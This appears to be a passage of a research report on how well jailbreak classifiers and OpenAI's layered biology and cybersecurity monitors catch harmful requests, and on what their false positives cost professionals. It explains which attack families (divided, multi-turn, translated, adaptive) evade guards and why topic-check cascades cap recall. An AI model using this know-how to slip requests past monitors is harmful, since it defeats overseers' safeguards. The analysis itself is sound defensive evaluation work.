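The published figures offer a hint about where the conflict comes from. For all seven rules, the accuracy, precision and recall agree with one another only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful. That is the share in the whole collection of 30,568, while the test set in the paper's description is 56% harmful. The ordinary results may therefore come from a random split of all the data, in which most harmful test prompts would share a source with the training examples. (The false positive rate at 0.25 would then be about 5%.)

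The harmless prompts may also have been unusually easy. Ahmed and colleagues say they sampled 15,000 of them from AlpacaEval, a public collection of everyday instructions, but *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of jailbreak classifiers, reports that AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. If the others are variants of those 805, many test prompts closely resembled prompts in the training set, and real traffic would produce higher scores.

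Another reason not to expect 100% recall at 0.03 in practice is that Ahmed and colleagues chose that threshold using the same 60 prompts on which they report the result. The gap between the highest harmless score and the threshold is 0.003, and another batch of structured prompts could easily score below the threshold. They also propose keeping 0.25 for most traffic and applying 0.03 only to prompts with telltale structural phrases. This would limit false positives, but it would protect only against attackers who use those phrases.

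It is also unclear to what extent the 60 prompts are structural. Ahmed and colleagues name the family after a published attack that breaks a request into parts, but they attribute the low scores to research and educational pretexts, which change a request's framing. The result is strong evidence that harmless-looking framing can defeat this encoder, but weaker evidence about requests broken into parts.

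### Recall by attack family in open classifiers

*SoK* tested the same published attack, which it describes as dividing a request into smaller parts. Wang, Ji and colleagues ran nine attack methods against a range of defences, four of which appear below. The original Llama Guard and WildGuard (from the Allen Institute for AI) are fine-tuned language models. Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a much smaller model, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. All four read only the request. *SoK* reports the share of prompts that got through, and the table gives recall, which is the remaining share.

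| Attack family | Prompts | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that users shared online | fixed | 44% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Added strings found by automatic search | tailored | 61% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Readable prompts found by automatic search | tailored | 52% | 58% | 98% | 99% |
| Prompts that another model keeps rewriting | adaptive | 54% | 6% | 94% | 93% |
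| Known templates, automatically altered | adaptive | 32% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Request divided within one prompt | tailored | 16% | 6% | 50% | 64% |
| Request in Bengali | fixed | 5% | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| Request spread over several turns | fixed | 3% | <1% | 24% | 26% |
| Request spread over several turns, adaptive | adaptive | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| **Average of the nine** | | 30% | 40% | 65% | 72% |

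WildGuard caught 65% of requests on average across the nine families, but its rates for most families were far from that average. It caught 97% on average over the five families at the top, which leave the request in one piece, and 25% over the three that divide it or spread it out. For GuardReasoner the two figures are 98% and 31%. Prompt Guard's rates are also either very high or very low, but for a different reason. It appears to recognise familiar templates, so it catches nearly every request that contains one and few others.

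These numbers are safer to compare down a column, where only the attack changes, than across a row. Wang, Ji and colleagues did not set the classifiers to a common false positive rate, and WildGuard's higher recall came with a false positive rate above 10% on harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. Several of the families have only 100 prompts, so WildGuard's 50% for divided requests has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

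A missed request does harm only if the guarded model answers it. The guarded model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded its answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the top grade for harmfulness. The divided requests succeeded 10% of the time without a classifier and 8% with WildGuard. WildGuard flagged half of them but prevented few harmful answers, because most of the requests it flagged would have failed anyway. When the fixed requests were spread over several turns, WildGuard reduced the success rate from 23% to 15%. The adaptive version succeeded 91% of the time without a classifier and 96% with WildGuard.

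The low success rate of divided requests may not hold for stronger models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small by current standards, and *SoK* does not separate cases where the model refused from cases where it failed to reassemble the request. A stronger model would fail to reassemble requests less often.

### Newer classifiers and newly written prompts

*SoK* leaves out ShieldGemma from Google, Granite Guardian from IBM and Qwen3Guard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests all three, along with seven other open classifiers, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of them written to sound like requests from businesses or researchers.

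Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall result, catching 82% of the harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 9% of the harmless ones. WildGuard caught 78% of the harmful prompts, Granite Guardian 3.3 77%, ShieldGemma-9B 32% and Llama Guard 3 8B 22%. But Qwen3Guard classified 91% of the public prompts correctly and only 34% of the new ones. Young suggests that it may have seen the public prompts in training or learned their style too closely, and notes that the results fit either explanation.

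The averages are also misleading when Young compares public prompts with new ones and concludes that all the classifiers did worse on the new ones. By the paper's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, while nearly all of the new ones were labeled harmful. A classifier that flags very little is right about the harmless prompts, so it scores higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 scored 51% on the public prompts and 25% on the new ones, but it caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts, so it did no worse on the new ones. Counting only harmful prompts also removes most of the drop for ShieldGemma-9B, but almost none of it for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts.

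The labels on the new prompts are open to dispute. Young's published examples of adversarial prompts include a question about which household chemicals never to mix, and a plea to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. Arguably, a classifier should allow both. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but they may all have applied the same overly strict rule.

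Most of the new prompts change the framing of a request but not its structure. The category closest to structural changes contains ten multi-step prompts, too few to rank the classifiers. Together, the ten classifiers let through 81% of these prompts. Researchers have also found that a change of style, rewriting harmful requests as poetry, got past the safeguards of many models.

Young also found that some classifiers answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which similarity-based classifiers cannot do. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Some prompts evidently bring back the instruction-following behaviour that these two models had before fine-tuning.

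*TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 classifiers on the output of reasoning models, includes an even starker failure that is not visible in the average. It uses the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Qwen3Guard-4B scored about 72% at judging the reasoning that models write before they answer, but it scored 0% under one group of attacks, meaning it correctly flagged none of the harmful examples.

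### ARBITER and its 96% recall

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report a much better result in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their classifier, ARBITER, caught 96.15% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones.

ARBITER is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a request, it separately writes the strongest cases that the request is harmless and that it is harmful, using at most 24 tokens for each. It then compares the two in at most 40 tokens, picks the stronger and gives a verdict, quoting the words it relied on if the verdict is "unsafe". If a visitor to the cooking website asked for something to put cheese on, one case would be that she wants crackers and the other that she wants a loaf. Islam and colleagues argue that a classifier that follows a single line of reasoning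 can settle too early on one reading of an ambiguous request.

The base model writes its own hypotheses for the training prompts, so the method needs no larger model as a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning would then average the training error over every token of the output, and the single word of the verdict would count for very little beside the reasoning. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the output and add the parts with fixed weights:

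*L* = *L*(verdict) + *L*(quoted words) + 0.5 *L*(winner) + 0.1 *L*(reasoning) + 0.1 *L*(format) + 0.2 *L*(alignment)

The alignment term is smaller when the model's internal representation of the comparison is closer to that of the correct hypothesis than to that of the incorrect one.

Weighing two hypotheses probably does not explain the 96%. Islam and colleagues used a dataset called WildGuardMix to train the version they tested on WildJailbreak, and they compared it with a model trained on the same data to give its verdict without reasoning. On WildGuardMix's own test set, the F1 scores were 88.9% with the two hypotheses and 88.0% without. On a second test set they were 81.9% and 81.7%, and on a third they were 68.8% and 71.9%, so the model without reasoning did better there. Versions trained on other data gained more from the method, but no comparison with and without reasoning exists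 for WildJailbreak. Two annotators also read 200 outputs of another version and found that the final verdict matched the written comparison of the hypotheses in only about 85% of them.

A larger uncertainty concerns what WildJailbreak measures. Its makers drew on jailbreaks that ordinary users had devised, a source in which role-play and other framing are common. Islam and colleagues report one figure for the whole set, without saying how many of the prompts are restructured. Suppose that a share *q* of the harmful prompts are. ARBITER missed 3.85% of all harmful prompts, and even if every miss was a restructured one, its recall on restructured prompts is at least

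1 − 0.0385 / *q*

ARBITER's recall on restructured prompts is at least 92% if they make up half of the prompts, but it could be as low as 62% if they make up a tenth. If they make up less than 3.85%, ARBITER could have missed every one. The result alone therefore doesn't establish whether ARBITER solves the problem or fails completely.

High recall on WildJailbreak is also easy to achieve if false positives don't matter. AprielGuard, the classifier that Islam and colleagues use for comparison, reached 96% too, but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. ARBITER improved on that by flagging 7.62%, though this rate is based on few harmless examples, since the reported figures imply between nine and ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. The rate also varies widely between tests, and the same version of ARBITER flagged 38% of harmless prompts on a set called AEGIS2.0.

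Reasoning also slows a classifier down. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per request on a single high-end processor, about ten times as long as a classifier without reasoning.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Ahmed, Young and Islam and their colleagues all used fixed prompts. A determined attacker would revise a prompt after a classifier caught it, so recall against such an attacker could be lower than they report.

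*SoK* uses three kinds of test, labeled in the second column of its table above. "Fixed" prompts are the same for every system. "Tailored" prompts are fitted to the guarded model, but every classifier guarding that model received the same ones. In the "adaptive" rows, the attack adjusted its prompts to each system, so each classifier received different ones.

The better classifiers held up against adaptation alone. WildGuard caught 94% and 100% of the prompts from the two adaptive methods that keep the request in one piece, but only 24% of the fixed prompts that spread it over several turns. It caught 2% when an adaptive attacker also spread the request out. The methods differ in other ways, such as how many attempts they allow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure. Still, dividing a request reduced detection by WildGuard and GuardReasoner more than adapting it did,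 and they caught almost nothing when an attacker did both. All these attackers were programs with limited budgets, whereas the people in Anthropic's red-teaming exercises could keep revising their approach for as long as the exercise ran.

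## Why does similarity work poorly for malware and pathogen requests?

Requests about malware and dangerous pathogens are hard for a similarity-based classifier to judge, even when nobody has restructured them. In both fields, people who prevent harm discuss the same subjects as people who cause it, and much of the work in a harmful project looks ordinary. The classifier therefore tends to flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

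### Shared vocabulary and ordinary steps

An analyst who studies malware has to describe what it does, a doctor treating an infectious disease asks how it spreads, and a toxicology student asks why a poison is poisonous. Their questions may be closer to the stored harmful examples than a real attacker's, because professionals use the exact terms and an attacker has a reason to avoid them. Similarly, a visitor to the cooking website in the earlier example who has coeliac disease and cannot eat wheat has to ask about bread to avoid it. The activation probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues tested often flagged harmless questions because they contained alarming words.

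A classifier that relies on similarity can also miss harmful requests, because most of the code in a malicious program does jobs that other programs also do, and much laboratory work is the same whatever the project. A request for help with one such step resembles thousands of harmless requests and may be identical to some of them. The classifier therefore can't detect the wider project from a single routine step, even if nobody tries to hide it.

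Good average results can hide both problems. Suppose that 1% of a service's requests concern cybersecurity, and that a classifier flags all of these and nothing else. It catches every harmful cybersecurity request, and its false positive rate over all traffic is only about 1%. Within cybersecurity, however, it flags attackers and defenders alike. The earlier limit on rules that use an embedding also applies within cybersecurity, where the total variation distance between harmful and harmless requests may be far smaller than in traffic as a whole.

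A better encoder would not remove all of the overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to look for weaknesses in code and may want either to repair them or to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for people working in good faith.

### OpenAI's three levels of cyber risk

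OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in March, divides risky cybersecurity requests and answers into three levels.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an unauthorised operation if someone misused it |
| High-risk dual use | Advanced work, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, that stops short of stealing data, deploying malware or causing other damage |
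| Harmful actions | Help with unauthorised or destructive actions against other people's systems, such as working malware or the theft of login details |

All three levels have the same topic. They differ mainly in the action, the target and the authorisation. The action ranges from teaching, through finding and testing weaknesses, to doing damage. The target may be a practice exercise, a well-defended system or a system that belongs to someone else. Authorisation separates a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, from an intruder who does the same thing uninvited. A description of the break-in wouldn't show who had permission.

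A classifier has some chance of detecting the action, because an explanation reads differently from a working program. It may also detect the target when the guarded model works as an agent, since the agent's commands can show which systems it contacts. It can't confirm authorisation from the conversation alone, because a user can falsely claim to have it. Similarity to known harmful requests mostly captures the topic, which is the only thing the levels share.

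OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar scale for biology. The lowest level covers general scientific explanations. The middle level covers help that would make a real difference to someone creating or working with a self-replicating biological agent, and explicitly includes beneficial work on vaccines and medicines. The highest level covers help with weaponisation, which is unlikely to have any legitimate use.

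OpenAI trained GPT-5 never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology. It trained GPT-5.4 to be as helpful as possible on dual-use cybersecurity in general, while refusing operational guidance for certain activities, such as creating malware. One plausible reason for the difference is that defenders can often fix a software weakness once they learn of it, but have no comparable fix for a pathogen. Under these policies, equally ambiguous requests can get a full answer in cybersecurity and only a general one in biology, so a single similarity threshold would not fit both.

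### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier example, where about 1% of requests were harmful, more than half of the flags were wrong. The share of wrong flags grows as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
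| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are right, a precision of 0.94%. In general, if *R* is the recall, *F* the false positive rate and π the share of requests that are harmful,

precision = *R*π / (*R*π + *F*(1 − π))

Here π is one in 100,000. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 0.99%, because nearly all flagged requests are harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, less than a hundredth of its current value.

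A flag still raises the probability that a request is harmful, from one in 100,000 to one in 106. The classifier wrongly stops about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so automatic blocking is worthwhile if answering a harmful request does more than 105 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That is surely true of real help towards an epidemic, but it is less obvious for a crude piece of malware that the attacker could easily find elsewhere. The comparison also assumes that the guarded model would have answered and that the attacker won't try again. If either assumption fails, blocking prevents less harm, but the 10,000 harmless users still lose their answers.

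The users whose harmless requests are blocked are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million harmless requests come from people who work in security or the life sciences, and that all the false positives are among their requests. The classifier then blocks one in ten of their harmless requests and none of anyone else's, even though its overall false positive rate is one in a thousand.

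Having people review the 10,095 flagged requests instead of blocking them automatically would take about 840 hours at five minutes each, or nearly nine hours for every harmful request found. If the 10 million requests arrived in one day, the company would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would also face the same ambiguity as the classifier whenever the text doesn't show who is asking or why.

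An operator can reduce the work of review by looking at accounts instead of single requests. OpenAI uses automated tools to analyse accounts more closely once they reach certain thresholds of flags, and people review some of them. But false positives cluster on specialists' accounts, so several flags on one account are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false positives fell at random. A security researcher with no harmful intent who triggers a flag with every tenth request would collect about five flags in 50 requests. Counting flags therefore separates specialists from the general public better than it separates attackers from specialists. OpenAI also looks for signs of malicious intent and for escalation towards harm, but it calls account-level enforcement relatively coarse and expects its monitoring to flag some "important and valuable uses" of the model.

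### Limiting the detail of the answer

Developers have responded in part by training the guarded model to limit what it says. OpenAI does this with *safe completions*, the training described earlier that judges the model's output. OpenAI argues that a general answer to a dual-use request may be safe while a sufficiently detailed one would help a malicious user, so the model can give everyone the general answer.

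OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse. On difficult prompts from experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, 82.9% of o3's answers and 92.1% of GPT-5's were free of prohibited content. On an adversarial sample of prompts resembling real traffic, the shares were 89.9% for o3 and 95.7% for GPT-5. In a separate exercise, red-teamers who held or were pursuing doctorates compared the two models and judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of cases (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). The models also differ in ways other than this method, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect, but OpenAI reports that its controlled experiments also found better safety and greater helpfulness.

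The main objection to safe completions is that professionals often need the same details that make an answer dangerous. A vaccine researcher already knows the general principles of her field, so an answer that stops there helps her little more than a refusal would. A test that counts only refusals, or only prohibited content, would still record that answer as a success. Safe completions can therefore replace visible false positives with vague answers that are harder to count.

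The method still requires the guarded model to recognise when an answer has become too detailed. In the test with red-teamers' prompts, nearly 8% of GPT-5's answers contained prohibited material. OpenAI relies on separate monitors to catch such answers, and those monitors need some definition of what to restrict.

### Written rules

Developers supply that definition by writing down which content they permit and which they restrict. OpenAI used its biology taxonomy to train GPT-5, to build the monitors around it and to identify accounts for human review. Written rules can permit an explanation of malware and restrict a working example of it, even if their embeddings are close together. They can also specify which factors matter in a borderline case, whereas a list of known harmful requests leaves the classifier to infer them.

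The rules have to set limits even where experts disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert judgement, particularly on dual-use technology, and may allow some high-risk content as a result. It thinks the policy is more likely to err by refusing too many harmless questions, because it is conservative.

A conservative rule can stop legitimate work even when a classifier applies it perfectly. If a vaccine researcher asks for detailed help that falls into the middle level of the biology scale, a monitor that withholds the answer has followed the policy correctly. OpenAI would count this as a true positive, even though the researcher's request was legitimate.

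OpenAI tested the monitor that applies its biology rules on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the restricted content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct under OpenAI's own rules. Some of those correct flags may still have concerned beneficial research. OpenAI says it chose high recall at the expense of precision and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

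Precision alone doesn't reveal how many harmless biology questions the monitor would flag. Rearranging the earlier formula, with *p* for precision, gives the false positive rate:

*F* = *R* × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The false positive rate on harmless test examples was about 46% if half of all the test examples contained restricted content, and about 5% if only a tenth did. Either rate would be for difficult examples, so the rate on a typical student's biology questions should be much lower. But harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in the test, so precision there could still be far below 64.7%.

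### Verified access for professionals

Developers can get evidence that a user has permission to do what she is asking about by checking, outside the conversation, who she is and what work she does. Limits on detail and written rules cannot establish that permission. OpenAI began a pilot programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It had announced in the GPT-5 card that it was building a similar programme for the life sciences, in which vetted customers would receive detailed answers to dual-use questions but no help with weaponisation.

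OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models without the system-level safeguards that screen ordinary users' cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models trained to refuse less. Applicants for either must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations about their work.

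Verified access can also make flags on the remaining traffic more informative. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose that professionals account for 9,000 of the 10,000 false positives and move to a verified service. If no attackers are approved, 95 of the remaining 1,095 flags are correct, or 8.7% instead of 0.94%. The percentage rises because the same classifier no longer screens most of the harmless requests it used to flag.

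OpenAI measured how much access changes what the models will do, using an internal set of requests for advanced security work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Fixing the classifier's false positives would therefore have helped professionals very little with the most advanced work unless the guarded model also changed. Daybreak Blue may still help with more common defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, for which OpenAI recommends it. The refusals also don't measure false positives, because OpenAI doesn't intend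 to offer all of this help to the general public.

An identity check can't show what someone will do with an answer. A qualified person may misuse her access, or an attacker may steal her account. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own unwanted actions. From 1 September 2026, it required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. For biology, OpenAI also notes that safety depends partly on the security controls of the organisations it admits.

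Verified access can also exclude people with good reasons to ask. A student may have no employer to vouch for her, and a volunteer who maintains free software may not want to hand over identity documents. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, concedes the programme may not suit everyone. At the time, OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join and planned to apply most checks to individual requests instead of whole accounts.

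### False positives in the safeguards for Astra

The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens after a flag. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model with special cybersecurity safeguards. In the developers' guide, OpenAI said the system would send suspicious requests to a less capable model and warned that this could happen to legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A user whose request was misclassified still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. By March, OpenAI had stopped this rerouting for cybersecurity and was blocking individual messages for some users instead.

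According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the new safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users and let them retry a request on a less capable model. The tenfold increase doesn't show how much the safeguards improved. Potentially harmful activity may be legitimate, so the increase could reflect higher recall, more false positives or both.

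On 1 September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned more explicitly that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. This could affect defensive security work, long-running agents, and tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work to repair weaknesses.

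Some of these interruptions would come from monitors in Astra's safeguards that check for unauthorised actions by the model. These monitors can stop a task even when the user's purpose is plainly harmless. A count of interrupted tasks would therefore include errors about the model's behaviour as well as errors about users' requests.

The same announcement says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wants the model to refuse all of these requests, so the percentages measure something like recall, and a model that refused every security question would score 100%.

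OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones, including those on sensitive or easily misread topics. This is compatible with the warning about friction because OpenAI ran the evaluation on the model without its system-level safeguards. The model could refuse fewer harmless requests while the classifiers around it blocked more of them. A security analyst is unlikely to care which component blocked her answer, so measuring the false positive rate she experiences would require testing the model and its safeguards together, on questions from her field.

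## What happens when a topic check decides which requests get a closer look?

OpenAI screens conversations about biology and cybersecurity by first using a fast *topical classifier*, which checks only whether a text concerns one of these fields. If it does, a slower *reasoning monitor* applies OpenAI's written rules to it. The monitor can distinguish a general explanation from detailed help, but it receives only what the classifier passes on, so a request that doesn't look like biology may never reach it.

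### From biology to cybersecurity

The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the design. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and use other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added the safeguards as a precaution.

The topical classifier first checks whether a text is related to biology. If so, the reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict, assigns the guarded model's answer to a level of the biology scale described earlier, or to none. The system then shows or withholds the answer. It runs on all the agent's traffic and scans users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

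OpenAI used the same two models to protect GPT-5 a month later without retesting them. By March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had a monitor of the same design for cybersecurity. The second stage sorts answers by the three levels of cyber risk. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that OpenAI trained to apply written policies. OpenAI did not report recall for either stage when it described this monitor.

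A flag from the cyber monitor did not always stop a message. OpenAI blocked high-risk messages on services where it keeps no record of conversations, unless the user had joined Trusted Access for Cyber. On other services, it relied on taking action against accounts later.

### The recall of a cascade

Let *R*₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage passes on, and *R*₂ the share of those that the second stage flags. The recall of the whole cascade is

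*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂

The figures below are invented.

| Harmful requests | Passed on by the first stage | Flagged by the second stage, of those it receives | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Restructured | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Restructured, with a perfect second stage | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the topic check passes only half of the restructured requests to the second stage, the system can catch at most 50% of them. Replacing a reasoning monitor that catches 90% of the requests it receives with a perfect one would add five percentage points to the total caught, while raising the topic check's recall on restructured requests from 50% to 98% would add 43.

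Suppose the cooking website hires a baker to read every message that its bread classifier flags. She would recognise the visitor's reorganised request, because she can see what its parts add up to. But the classifier gave the request a low score for bread, so she never sees it.

The same multiplication reduces false positives. If the first stage sends 5% of harmless requests to the second, and the second wrongly flags 2% of those, the cascade wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Nearly all of these errors will affect people who ask about the sensitive field, for the reasons given in the previous section.

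### The published recall of each stage

OpenAI tested the two stages of the biology monitor separately.

| Stage | What it has to distinguish | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Restricted content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80.4%, but this is only an illustration, because the test sets differ. The topical classifier was tested on data resembling ordinary traffic, while the reasoning monitor was tested on the hard cases described in the previous section. The cascade would probably catch more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. It could catch a much smaller share of restructured ones, because the topical classifier's 96% recall may not hold for them.

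The 96% is the share of biology-related texts that the classifier recognised as biology. Most such texts in ordinary traffic are harmless, so the figure doesn't measure recall for harmful requests. The test also used synthetic labels, which presumably means that another model labelled the texts. If that model failed to detect the subject of a restructured request, it would have labelled the request "non-biological", and the test would have counted a miss by the topical classifier as a correct answer.

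### Cost, speed and a generous first stage

Developers accept the ceiling on recall because running a reasoning model on every message would be expensive. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a topic check saves. Suppose that 2% of all texts are about biology. With a recall of 96% and a precision of 73.7%, the topical classifier passes on

0.96 × 2% / 0.737 ≈ 2.6%

of all texts. If the reasoning monitor costs 100 times as much per text as the topical classifier, the cascade costs 1 + 0.026 × 100 = 3.6 units per text on average, compared with 100 for running the reasoning monitor on everything. Most users also avoid a delay, since a conversation about holiday plans doesn't have to wait for a model to reason about it.

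Passing a harmless text to the second stage also does little harm. It uses some computation, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage clears the text. The operator can therefore set a much lower threshold than would be tolerable for a classifier that blocks requests itself. OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall on biology and accepted that about a quarter of the texts passed on would be about something else.

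A low threshold helps most with requests that still seem slightly related to biology. If a restructured request scores no higher than ordinary homework or programming questions, the operator can catch it only by sending many of those questions to the reasoning monitor too. The monitor would then process a large part of all traffic, and the first stage would save little computation.

### Topics that reappear in the answer

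The 50% ceiling in the example applies to a cascade that checks only requests. OpenAI's cascade also checks answers, which may name a subject that the request concealed. If the visitor to the cooking website gets her recipe in plain English, the topical classifier may recognize the topic from the words "flour", "yeast" and "oven". An agent's tool use can also reveal the topic, for example if the assistant looks up how long a loaf takes to bake.

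Suppose that the topical classifier passes on 50% of restructured requests and 80% of the answers to them. If its misses are independent, the share of exchanges in which it passes on at least one of the two texts is

1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90%

The ceiling on recall rises from 50% to 90%. The increase is smaller if the answers to the best-disguised requests are also the hardest to recognise, which would happen if the guarded model answered in the same unusual form as the request.

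Tests of GPT-5 suggest that harmful answers are often recognisable. Red-teamers on a platform run by Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, tried 28,367 times to get help with biological weapons and filed 277 detailed reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. It found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 answers and that the grading rubric had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. However, the review covered jailbreaks in general and did not separately examine requests that hid their topic.

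### Anthropic's first stage

The first stage of the cascade in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* looks for jailbreak attempts instead of sensitive topics. A student's plain question about viruses would then not need a closer look just because it concerns biology. A request that hides its subject might still get one if something else about it is suspicious.

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade has a harder job than a topic check. It is fairly clear whether a text is about biology, and a developer can collect millions of examples of texts that are and aren't. Jailbreaks keep changing, so a classifier trained on familiar ones may miss a new one. The formula for recall applies to this cascade too, because the second stage never examines what the first stage misses.

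### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls *activation classifiers*, to the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two more capable models in a family of three. It uses the probes in two places.

The topic check now combines a probe with an updated version of the older topical classifier, and the system passes a text to the reasoning monitor if either flags it. Adding a detector in this way can't lower the first stage's recall. If each detector caught half of the restructured requests and their misses were independent, together they would catch 75%. A probe might well catch requests that the older classifier misses, since the guarded model's internal states may represent a subject that the text conceals.

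The system can also check the answer while the model is writing it. If the probes detect a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the probes raise a false alarm, the user has a short wait. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases, and has to train the probes separately for each model because internal states differ between models.

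OpenAI also published the recall of the whole cascade for the first time in this series of system cards. It measured recall on difficult examples, which included borderline requests from real traffic, cases from its own investigations and synthetic conversations.

| Field | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

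In both fields the overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if the figures cover the same conversations, checking answers caught 58% of the biology conversations that checking prompts missed (7.1 of 12.3 percentage points) and 23% of the cybersecurity ones (5.7 of 25.1 points).

If the system missed prompts and answers independently, overall recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, so when the system misses a prompt, it tends to miss the answer too. In cybersecurity the misses overlap almost completely, and checking both raises recall by less than one percentage point over checking answers alone. The table doesn't show which stage is responsible. The topical classifier may not have flagged either text as being about cybersecurity,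 or the reasoning monitor may have classified both as acceptable.

The figures do set a minimum for the topic check's recall, because a cascade can't flag a conversation that its first stage never passes on. The first stage must have passed on some part of at least 94.8% of the biology conversations and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. That is reassuring for biology, but as with ARBITER, recall on restructured requests could be much lower than the average. If restructured requests made up a tenth of the biology test, recall on them could be as low as 48%.

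### Attacks by outside testers

Outside testers have attacked each version of the system, and the results given here come from OpenAI's summaries of their work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that defeated some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure. It also considered this monitoring more robust than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do. FAR.AI then spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found one potential way past the monitor, but it made the answers substantially worse.

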